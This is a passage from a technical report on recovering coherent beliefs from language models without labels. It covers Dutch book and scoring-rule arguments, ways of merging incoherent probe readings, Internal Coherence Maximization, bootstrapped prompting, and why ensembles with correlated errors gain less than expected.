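The classic argument for coherence is about someone who will buy or sell any bet at a price equal to their credence. With the credences from the weather example, they pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it is warm and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it is rainy. They also sell, for $0.20, a ticket that obliges them to pay $1 if it is both, so they have spent $1.10 overall. They get back $1 on balance if the day is warm, rainy or both, and nothing if it is cold and dry. They lose at least $0.10 whatever happens, which is the amount by which their credences violated the inequality.

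A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. According to the Dutch book theorem, one exists for every incoherent set of credences. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that coherent credences never allow a Dutch book. Hess and Levine add that a bookmaker can stay safe by checking only one bet for each face of the polytope. In the weather example, these are the four bets that each pay out in exactly one world. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how incoherent a model's forecasts are by the largest guaranteed profit.

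The Dutch book argument has known weaknesses as a reason to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. Some incoherence even seems reasonable. A person who can't tell whether a complicated formula is a logical truth may sensibly have a credence of 0.5 in it, although coherence requires 0 or 1. The link to betting is weaker still for probes, since nobody has to accept bets at odds set by a probe's outputs.

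A second argument uses penalties for inaccuracy instead of bets. Bruno de Finetti defined coherence both ways, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the two definitions are equivalent. A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty once the truth is known. The best-known rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

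A scoring rule is proper if people minimize their expected penalty only by reporting their actual credence. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with someone whose credence in an event is 0.6. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference, reporting 0.65 would lower it from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is not proper. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is the surprise defined earlier, is also proper.

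Predd and colleagues prove that for every continuous proper scoring rule, any incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible world. No coherent set has such an alternative. The alternative is the nearest coherent set, if the distance from $p$ to $q$ is defined as the extra penalty to expect under that rule from reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$. This distance is squared distance for the Brier score and binary KL for the logarithmic rule. Binary KL with its arguments swapped doesn't arise from any proper scoring rule in this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

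In the weather example, the total Brier penalties before and after the repair are:

| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Warm and dry | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Cold and rainy | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Cold and dry | 0.890 | 0.820 |

The penalty falls by about 0.0033 in three worlds and by more in the fourth. As Hess and Levine state the theorem, the improvement is always at least as large as the incoherence score, which is 0.0033 here. The penalty falls in every world because the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the credences to that world's corner, and moving from a point outside a convex shape to the nearest point of the shape brings you closer to all of its corners.

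### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the total, not to each credence. Suppose the day turns out warm and dry. The repair moved two credences in the wrong direction, lowering "warm" from 0.7 to 0.667 and raising "warm and rainy" from 0.2 to 0.233. The total improved only because the credence in "rainy" fell.

The same limit applies to repeated readings of one statement. Suppose three probes output 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the statement is true. Their Brier penalties add up to 1.55, while using the average of 0.3 three times gives 1.47, so merging beats a typical reading. But the probe that output 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, against 0.49 for the average, so someone who knew which probe to trust would do better using it alone.

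The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, and a coherent set of credences can still be wrong throughout. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has listed the worlds correctly. If two statements are not quite opposites, forcing their credences to sum to one can make both less accurate.

In one experiment, making real forecasts logically consistent improved their accuracy only a little. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made using web searches. For each question from a forecasting benchmark, they had another model write related questions: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Making the forecasts fully consistent lowered the average Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same question, without adjusting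 them for consistency, lowered it by 6.6%.

Yuan and colleagues warn that this kind of repair can reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the total penalty for a group of related questions. The benchmark scores only the original question in each group, and a repair can make the answer to that question worse while improving the rest.

Their own method did better. They trained a small language model to revise all the forecasts in a group together, using the reasoning behind each. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the score fell by only 2.7%, about as much as with the simple repair. If forecasts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but working out which takes other information. Probe readings come with no written reasoning, so a method for merging them would have to get that information elsewhere,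 for example from each probe's record on labelled questions.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the merged credences are what the model believes. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) explicitly limits his theory to people whose credences really are incoherent, and sets aside those who only appear incoherent because of flawed measurement. These cases are hard to tell apart with probes. The merging calculation is the same whether a reading of 0.7 for "warm" reflects a conflict inside the model or comes from a badly fitted probe on a model whose internal estimates are coherent.

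### Repair first or average first?

A researcher with several probes that give incoherent credences could make each probe's credences coherent before averaging them, or average first and then make the result coherent. Pettigrew shows that the order can matter. In his example, two flu experts assign credences to a pandemic happening in 2019 and to it not happening. Amira assigns 0.5 and 0.1, and Benito assigns 0.2 and 0.6.

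Minimizing squared distance repairs a pair like this by adding the same amount to both credences, which gives Amira 0.7 and 0.3 and Benito 0.3 and 0.7. Their average credence in a pandemic is 0.5, whether we repair or average first. Minimizing a version of KL divergence without the terms for an event not happening multiplies both credences by the same number instead. Amira then has 0.83 and 0.17, and Benito has 0.25 and 0.75. Repairing first gives an average credence in a pandemic of 0.54, but averaging first gives 0.50. Both orders give 0.56 if we use a geometric average, which multiplies the two people's credences in each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to one.

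Pettigrew proves that, among a broad family of distances, only squared distance fits with plain averaging in this way. He also proves that, in the same family, only this version of KL fits with geometric averaging when we measure from the coherent set to the readings. So someone with a reason to prefer one way of averaging also has a reason to prefer the matching distance, though Pettigrew doesn't take this as an argument for either pair.

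Most of his results are for lists of statements of which exactly one is true. When statements overlap, the order of averaging and repairing can matter even with squared distance. Suppose one probe has the incoherent weather credences 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and another has the coherent credences 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Averaging them first gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which is already coherent. Repairing the first probe before averaging gives about 0.583, 0.483 and 0.217. Hess and Levine's method merges all the readings in one step, which with squared distance is equivalent to averaging first. One probe's error can then cancel another's before the credences are made coherent.

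### Sources that are each coherent

Some sources are coherent on their own and conflict only with one another. For example, a researcher can rescale a model's word probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question so that they sum to one. Each prompt then yields a coherent set, but different prompts yield different sets. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009) extended their repair procedure to conflicting opinions in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*.

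Hess and Levine argue that summing distances over the stated credences is wrong here, because the result then depends on how a source expresses itself. In their example, a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. If the sky must be either cloudy or sunny, this implies a 30% chance of sun. Stating that 30% as well would add no information, but it would add a term to the sum and so give the meteorologist more influence.

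They solve this by working out which probabilities follow from each source's statements and comparing those. The comparison can use every event whose probability can be worked out this way, or only the smallest events from which the rest can be built. For the meteorologist, the smallest events are rain (0.4), clouds without rain (0.3) and sun (0.3). Each source's distance is an average over its own list of events, so a source with a longer list doesn't count for more.

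Including the probabilities implied by the experts' stated credences can change the merged result a lot. One of Hess and Levine's examples works like an election with four candidates, A, B, C and D. One expert gives a 0.5 chance that A or B wins and a 0.9 chance that A, B or C wins. Another gives 0.3 to "A or B", 0.2 to "B or C" and 0.6 to D. Merging only the stated credences with binary KL gives "B or C" 0.25. But the first expert's figures imply that C alone has a 0.4 chance, so "B or C" must have at least a 0.4 chance by those figures. When the calculation includes the implied probabilities, "B or C" rises to between 0.42 and 0.46, depending on the version, and B no longer gets zero probability as it does under the simpler method.

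Hess and Levine tested these ideas on a word puzzle. The task is to guess a missing letter, as in EM*IL, from two sources. One uses the letters before the gap and the other the letters after it, and both rely on how often letter sequences occur in common English words. Seven letters occur both after EM and before IL. These are the credences for four of them:

| Letter | From the letters before | From the letters after | Merged with KL | Merged with the transpose |
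|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The KL column comes from a version that drops the terms for a letter not being chosen, which makes it a geometric average. A low credence from either source counts heavily against a letter, so this version favors letters with reasonably high credence from both. The transpose gives the plain average. Both methods rank A first, which is correct for EMAIL, although the source that uses the preceding letters gives E more credence than A.

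Across all five-letter words in a list of 10,000 common words, the KL methods ranked the right letter first about 34% of the time and the transpose about 33%. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The one-point difference is too small to favor either method. The test didn't involve a language model, and it doesn't show how much merging helped, because Hess and Levine don't report how often each source was right on its own.

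The methods above treat all sources as equally trustworthy. One way to set weights without labels is to give more weight to the more coherent sources. Collins, Mandel and colleagues studied this idea in people in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. In one task, students gave probabilities to groups of related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Giving more weight to coherent people could make the group's average more accurate, but favoring them very strongly sometimes made it less accurate. Coherence on one task was also a limited predictor of accuracy on another.

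Weighting probes this way has the same weakness as using the CCS consistency loss on its own. In the weather example, a probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement would get the highest possible weight, because its outputs are perfectly coherent. They fit a day that is equally likely to be warm and rainy or cold and dry.

### How the cost grows

To find the merged credences, Hess and Levine search over the probabilities of the worlds. The computer starts by giving every world the same probability, then adds up the worlds in which each statement is true and measures how far the resulting credences are from the readings. It adjusts the probabilities to shrink that distance, keeping them at or above zero and making sure they sum to one. Every set of credences it tries is coherent by construction. For $n$ readings and $N$ worlds, the time needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the answer grows in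 proportion to

$$n N \log\left(\frac{N}{\epsilon}\right)$$

More readings of the same statements add little computation, because they increase $n$ but not $N$. The 600 credences from 40 layers, three statements and five wordings would involve only four worlds if the statements were the ones about the weather. Adding statements can take far more computation, because each new statement that is logically unrelated to the others doubles the number of worlds. Ten such statements have 1,024 worlds, and thirty have over a billion. Logical relations reduce the number. For example, if exactly one of thirty statements is true, there are only thirty worlds.

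Counting implied probabilities also requires more computation. In the letter puzzle, each source's credences in 26 letters determine the probabilities of about 67 million possible groups of letters. Hess and Levine therefore compared the sources only on single letters.

Baioletti and Capotorti (2023) note that memory use grows exponentially in correction methods based on a standard test of probabilistic consistency. They propose a method whose memory use grows only polynomially. It uses mixed integer programming, a type of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, and can still take a very long time on hard problems.

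Yuan and colleagues reconcile forecasts only within small groups, so contradictions between statements in different groups go unnoticed. They say that cost and running time kept them from enforcing consistency across large numbers of related forecasts.

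## How can the laws of probability be imposed while beliefs are extracted?

Repairing a set of credences doesn't change the probes that produced them, so they will make the same mistakes on the next set of statements. Coherence can also be used earlier, to train the probes or to choose between possible answers. CCS does this in a small way, by penalizing a probe whose credences in "Yes" and "No" don't sum to one. Later work extends the idea to many probes and statements, to other kinds of network, and to the model's own outputs.

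### Training many probes together

Hess and Levine keep the structure of the CCS loss but generalize both of its parts:

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{I}(q) + \mathcal{J}(q)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ measures how incoherent the credences $q$ are, and $\mathcal{J}$ measures how indecisive they are. The measure chosen for $\mathcal{I}$ is the incoherence score $L^*$, the distance from the credences to the nearest coherent set.

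The CCS consistency loss is the case with one statement and its negation. Suppose the two credences sum to $1 + d$. Under squared distance, the nearest coherent pair lowers each of them by $d/2$. If the dissimilarity is $2(p-q)^2$, the score is

$$L^* = 2\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2 = d^2 = (q_{\text{yes}} + q_{\text{no}} - 1)^2$$

which is the CCS consistency loss.

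Other distances give other losses. For small $d$, both binary KL and its transpose give approximately

$$L^* \approx \frac{d^2}{4\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the average that CCS uses as its final reading. This penalizes the same error more when the credences are extreme. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 have a loss of about 0.010, while 0.95 and 0.15 have a loss of about 0.028, although both pairs sum to 1.1.

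The full proposal has a probe for every layer and uses a single incoherence score for all the probes' credences across all the wordings. If the statements are logically related, the score also penalizes violations of rules such as P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Each training step would begin by finding the coherent set nearest to the probes' current credences. The computer would then adjust the probes' weights to shrink the distance. Hess and Levine prove that the computer can treat the nearest coherent set as fixed while calculating this adjustment, as long as that set changes smoothly enough with the readings. With squared distance, the incoherence term pulls each credence toward its value in that set, which is the combined prediction. In the weather example, the credences 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 had a nearest coherent set of 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233, so this term would lower the first two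 and raise the third.

Adding conjunctions might also determine whether a high probe output means true or false, as Burns and colleagues suggested for CCS. On a warm, dry day, a probe that gets every answer backwards would give 0 to "warm" and 1 to both "rainy" and "warm and rainy". These credences are incoherent because "warm and rainy" can't be more probable than "warm", so the loss would penalize them without any labels.

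Hess and Levine favor using many probes because they guess that each one picks up a different heuristic. They would take a score near zero as a sign that the model has beliefs about the statements. These beliefs can be uncertain and still coherent, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A high score is ambiguous because the probes may have found the wrong heuristics.

A low score would be hard to interpret too. Training pushes the score down, so it would have to stay low on new statements to mean much. Training also pulls the probes toward one another, so they could all be tracking the same heuristic, and their agreement would then be little more evidence than a single probe provides. It isn't clear how serious these problems are, because Hess and Levine ran no experiment on a language model.

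### The cost of rewarding decisiveness

The CCS confidence loss, which penalizes the smaller of two credences, has no obvious equivalent for a longer list of statements. One of the replacements Hess and Levine suggest is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega) \ln \pi(\omega)$$

The sum runs over the possible worlds $\omega$, and $\pi(\omega)$ is the probability of each. For a single statement, the entropy is 0.69 at a credence of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and zero at 1. When several distributions over worlds fit the merged credences, the penalty uses the one with the highest entropy. Another option is to find the least decisive set of coherent credences and reward the probes for being far from it. For the weather statements, that set is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the credences that result when all four worlds have the same probability.

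All of these terms penalize uncertainty even when it is justified. For a coin flip, the CCS loss is lower for an unfounded 90% than for the correct 50%, even though Hess and Levine count 50% as a belief when all the readings agree on it.

Training can't adjust a linear probe's credence in a coin flip separately, because the same weights apply to every statement. But it can lower the loss by making all the weights larger. Suppose the probe's scores for a statement and its negation are 0.4 and −0.4, so the credences are 0.60 and 0.40. Multiplying the weights by five changes the credences to 0.88 and 0.12, which are just as coherent but more extreme. A score of exactly zero still gives 0.5, but if the weights grow enough, even a score slightly above or below zero gives a credence near 1 or 0. How extreme the credences are therefore depends partly on how long training lasts. A researcher could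 correct this afterwards by using questions with known answers to rescale the scores, but that requires labels.

Hess and Levine also consider dropping the second term. They suppose that the probe's score, before the sigmoid, contains random noise with variance $S^2$. Since the sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, noise changes a credence less when it is close to 0 or 1. For a probe aiming at credences of $p$ and $1-p$, the expected incoherence under either version of binary KL is about

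$$\frac{S^2\,p(1-p)}{2}$$

This is 0.125 $S^2$ when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.045 $S^2$ when $p$ is 0.9, so minimizing incoherence alone might favor decisive probes.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the noise is fixed. If the noise comes from the hidden states, a probe with smaller weights has less of it, and a probe with all its weights at zero has no noise and exactly zero incoherence. The argument also applies to squared distance, yet Schouten and Bloem's probes did badly when trained on the CCS consistency loss alone.

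### Treating negation as a change of sign

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested a method on language models, but only for an event and its complement. They asked Google's Gemma 2 questions about dice, such as how likely it is to roll a 5 on a six-sided die, and separately asked about the complement, rolling any other number. Dice have known probabilities, so a researcher can check whether the readings are accurate as well as coherent. For each question, they stored the last token's hidden state in the final layer.

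They then trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and reconstructs it. The encoder turns each hidden state into ten numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from them. The encoder gives a range for each latent variable instead of one exact value, and a penalty keeps these ranges close to a bell curve centered on zero. Training alternates between two tasks:

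1. Compress the hidden state for a question and reconstruct it.
2. Compress it again, reverse the sign of the first latent variable, leave the other nine alone, and decode. The result should match the hidden state for the complementary question.

The second task forces the difference between a question and its complement into the first latent variable, which changes sign between the two, as log-odds do. If an event has log-odds of 1.4, or a probability of about 0.8, its complement has log-odds of −1.4. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the first latent variable as log-odds and convert it to a probability with a sigmoid. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated ones.

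Reversing the sign of a number always produces two probabilities that sum to one, which is only algebra. The real test is to encode the two questions separately and see whether the first latent variable takes opposite values. Zhu and colleagues trained on 1,728 questions and their complements, and tested on 480 more about combinations of dice that were not in the training set:

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
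|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then rescaled to sum to one | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder without the sign change | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

Incoherence here is the average gap between one and the sum of the two probabilities. The autoencoder's estimates were much more coherent than the model's stated ones, and removing the second task made them much less so. But they were no more accurate than the stated probabilities, and simply dividing each stated probability by the pair's total removed more of the incoherence. (The paper calls the last difference statistically insignificant, but its own confidence intervals are far apart.)

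The autoencoder's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated probabilities, so it seems to have found mostly the same estimates that the model would write down. This isn't surprising, since the final layer feeds the output directly. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by changing the prompt to put both events in one question and let the model reason before answering. Incoherence fell to about zero, the correlation with the truth rose to 0.81 and the mean squared error fell to 0.07. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

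The linear probe is a weak comparison because it clearly overfit. It was almost perfect on the training questions but useless on new ones. A probe with a penalty on large weights might have done much better.

On the training questions, the correlation between the autoencoder's estimates and the truth was 0.83 with hidden states from the final layer and 0.89 with those from four layers earlier, but −0.76 with those from layer 25 of 41. The sign of the first latent variable is arbitrary, as it is in CCS, because reversing it for every question leaves both training tasks unchanged. The negative correlation therefore doesn't have to mean that the middle layers represent probabilities backwards. To find out whether a high estimate means a high or a low probability, someone has to compare the estimates with known or stated probabilities.

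Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 were similar but weaker. The autoencoder reduced incoherence from 0.24 to 0.07, while the mean squared error rose from 0.097 to 0.113. Better coherence did not make the estimates more accurate in either model.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, don't use hidden states at all. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each claim in a dataset the label True or False, using the word probabilities of a pretrained model (one trained to predict text but not yet to hold conversations). It looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

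$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is called mutual predictability. To compute it, the researcher takes each claim in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt, and records the probability the model assigns to that claim's label.

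One of their examples has four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Labelling the second and third claims True and the other two False involves no contradiction, but the labels don't fit any single idea of harmlessness. Labelling the second and fourth True and the other two False does fit one, so each label is easier to predict from the others. The reverse labelling, with the first and third True, is just as consistent, but it scores lower because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean. ICM can therefore use these meanings to tell a labelling from its reverse, which CCS can't do.

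Mutual predictability is not a law of probability, and "coherence" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this report. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains a closely related measure with an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers (35%) and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. These percentages all come from one distribution that obeys the laws of probability. The search picks its most probable combination, which is mayonnaise on both, even though mayonnaise is not the most popular sauce for either food.

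Qiu and colleagues measure the probability of a whole combination of labels by predicting each label from the ones before it. ICM predicts each label from all the others, which leaves out how common the combination is. For example, suppose 1% of people used mayonnaise on both foods and the other 99% used it on neither. Knowing that someone used it on one food would make it certain that they used it on the other, so mayonnaise on both would get the highest possible mutual predictability despite being rare.

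A contradiction-free set of labels describes a single possible world, so ICM's labels can't express a credence of 0.5. ICM would have to label even a claim about a future coin flip True or False. This limitation matters less for questions with settled answers, the kind Wen and colleagues used.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, since each extra claim doubles the number. ICM uses an approximate search instead:

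1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the existing labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the clashing pair and keep the ones with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

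The search can revisit claims that already have labels, so it can correct early errors. On one dataset, starting with only wrong labels moderately lowered the final accuracy.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and tested them on new claims. The GSM8K dataset asks whether a solution to a school math problem is correct, TruthfulQA asks whether an answer to a question about a common misconception is true, and Alpaca asks which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

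| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Training on human annotators' labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

ICM did nearly as well as correct labels on the first two datasets and better than human annotators on the third. The comparison with CCS is less clear, because CCS only fits a linear probe, while the ICM result comes from a model with further training. However, Wen and colleagues gave CCS an advantage by using test labels to choose its best layer and direction.

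The ban on contradictions contributed less than mutual predictability did. Removing the ban lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it led the search to give every claim the same label almost every time, since identical labels are easy to predict from one another. The ban mainly prevented useless solutions like this one, much as the second loss does in CCS.

ICM can also produce better labels than people. In guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, it was about 80% accurate, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators scored 60%. But it can find only concepts that the prompt makes salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues made a dataset in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Anthropic, where many of the researchers worked, also lists long inputs as a limitation, since many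 labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. To train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers used a variant that trains the model further on the labelled examples instead of putting them in the prompt.

### Bootstrapping as a cheaper substitute

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. They began with few-shot prompting, which puts a few labelled examples of the task in the prompt. Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Much of the improvement on the datasets they tested therefore comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

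Shrivastava and colleagues mainly replace ICM with bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first labels some claims without any examples. A random selection of these claims, half labelled True and half False, then serves as the examples in prompts for labelling a new batch, and that batch provides the examples for the next round. When they also removed contradictions after each round, two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Further training of the model, instead of prompting, closed 91% to 99%.

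Bootstrapping doesn't explicitly score mutual predictability, but its labels still tend to fit together because each new label depends on earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, labelling claims one at a time like this samples each complete set of labels with its joint probability. A search would instead look for the most probable set.

Bootstrapping is much faster than ICM. Every step of ICM rechecks all the existing labels, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of claims. ICM took Shrivastava and colleagues hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* also uses bootstrapping and tests it under harder conditions.

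Shrivastava and colleagues also give reasons to discount some of ICM's results. On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions uses the correct labels. If two answers to the same question are both false, the rule requires them to have the same label. For example, the dataset has London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers to a question about the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. All four are false, so once a model labels Rome correctly, the rule gives it the correct labels for the other three. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may also have lowered the scores of the methods that ICM was compared with.

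They had trouble reproducing ICM as well. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to identify it.

Qiu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they repeatedly revised a small Llama model's answers to math problems to make them fit together better. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the best round in each run averaged 45.9%. Picking the best round in hindsight exaggerates the peak. However, in early tests they also saw runs settle on answers that fit together well but were often wrong. To counter this, they drew half of the new answers without looking at the current ones.

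The unsupervised methods also gained little from more data. When the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, but the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on many correct labels teaches the model something new, whereas an unsupervised method can only bring out what is already there.

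### Hidden states or outputs?

The methods read different things and rely on different assumptions:

| Method | What it reads | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Hess and Levine's proposal | Hidden states at every layer | The logical relations are listed correctly, and few features other than truth obey them |
| Zhu and colleagues' autoencoder | Hidden states at one layer | A question and its complement differ in one number that changes sign |
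| ICM | Word probabilities | The concept named in the prompt is prominent in the model |
| Bootstrapping | Word probabilities | The model's first guesses are good enough to build on |

A method that reads word probabilities is poorly suited to detecting a difference between what a model takes to be true and what it writes. If a model consistently imitates a popular falsehood, labels based on its outputs will probably contain that falsehood, and they may still predict one another very well. Probes on earlier layers could in principle do better, but the autoencoder's main results come from the final layer. Nobody has reported a test of Hess and Levine's scheme.

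Mutual predictability can also be measured on hidden states instead of outputs. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe that does this, and it performed about as well as CCS on a few datasets, often close to a probe trained with labels. They explain that both methods favor directions that separate the two groups of answers by a wide margin. ICM's large lead over CCS in the earlier table may therefore come more from using the model's outputs and further training than from a better definition of coherence.

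## Do many layers, prompts or probes together beat the best one?

Hess and Levine's example uses 40 layers and five wordings, which gives 200 readings of each statement. Their advantage over one good reading depends on how often they are wrong about the same statements, which nobody has measured for this scheme. Other researchers have combined layers, prompts and whole models on a smaller scale. Their ensembles (sets of predictors whose outputs are combined) usually beat the average member. They beat the best member by less, and sometimes do worse than it. The clearest gains over the best member are in calibration, not accuracy.

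### How correlation limits an average

Suppose each of $k$ predictors has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is the mean of all $k^2$ entries in the table of variances and covariances. Of these entries, $k$ equal $s^2$ and the other $k(k-1)$ equal $rs^2$, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\,r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

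Adding predictors shrinks only the second term. This is the share of the original variance that remains:

| Predictors | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% | 91% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 50.4% | 90.1% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the first dozen predictors do nearly all the good that any number could do.

The reciprocal of the same formula, $k/(1+(k-1)r)$, gives the number of independent predictors that would reduce the variance by the same amount. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. If the 200 readings in Hess and Levine's example had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to just under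 two independent readings.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the readings share. If every reading is 0.2 too high, the average of a thousand readings is still 0.2 too high. The expected squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias, so the shared bias still contributes error even when averaging removes nearly all the variance. The readings may also agree closely, which makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

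The formula assumes that all the predictors are equally good. If they aren't, averaging them can be less accurate than using the best one alone. For example, if two unbiased predictors have errors with a correlation of 0.5, their plain average is worse than the better predictor once the other's typical error is about 1.3 times as large. An ensemble can therefore be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best. Finding the best member usually requires labels, though, so improving on the average is still useful to someone who has none.

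### Why readings from one model err together

Each layer adds to a running total, so neighboring layers hold much of the same information, including the same mistakes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements without the word "not". From layer 4 onward, they separated true from false almost perfectly on statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost completely reversed true and false. Averaging those probes would reproduce the reversal. Probes from the middle layers transferred well, so choosing a suitable layer matters more here than using many.

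Rephrasing the question doesn't change what the model learned in training. If it learned a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer to every wording. Repeated samples have even more in common because they also share the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek answered nine trivia questions wrong, and in four of those cases three further samples all agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet's eight wrong answers, though these counts are small. Agreement among the samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.92 and 0.96 for the models' stated confidence.

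### Votes among different models

Different models might seem a better source of independent errors, but they make many of the same mistakes too. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers. Three of the tests asked how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The fourth asked which of two chatbot responses was better. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

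| Test | Majority vote of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench (better response) | 92.7 | 95.5 |

On MNLI, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, so the vote beat the average by 4.5 points but only matched the best model. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about the answers too. But the models' errors were also strongly correlated on the sentence pairs that people found easy.

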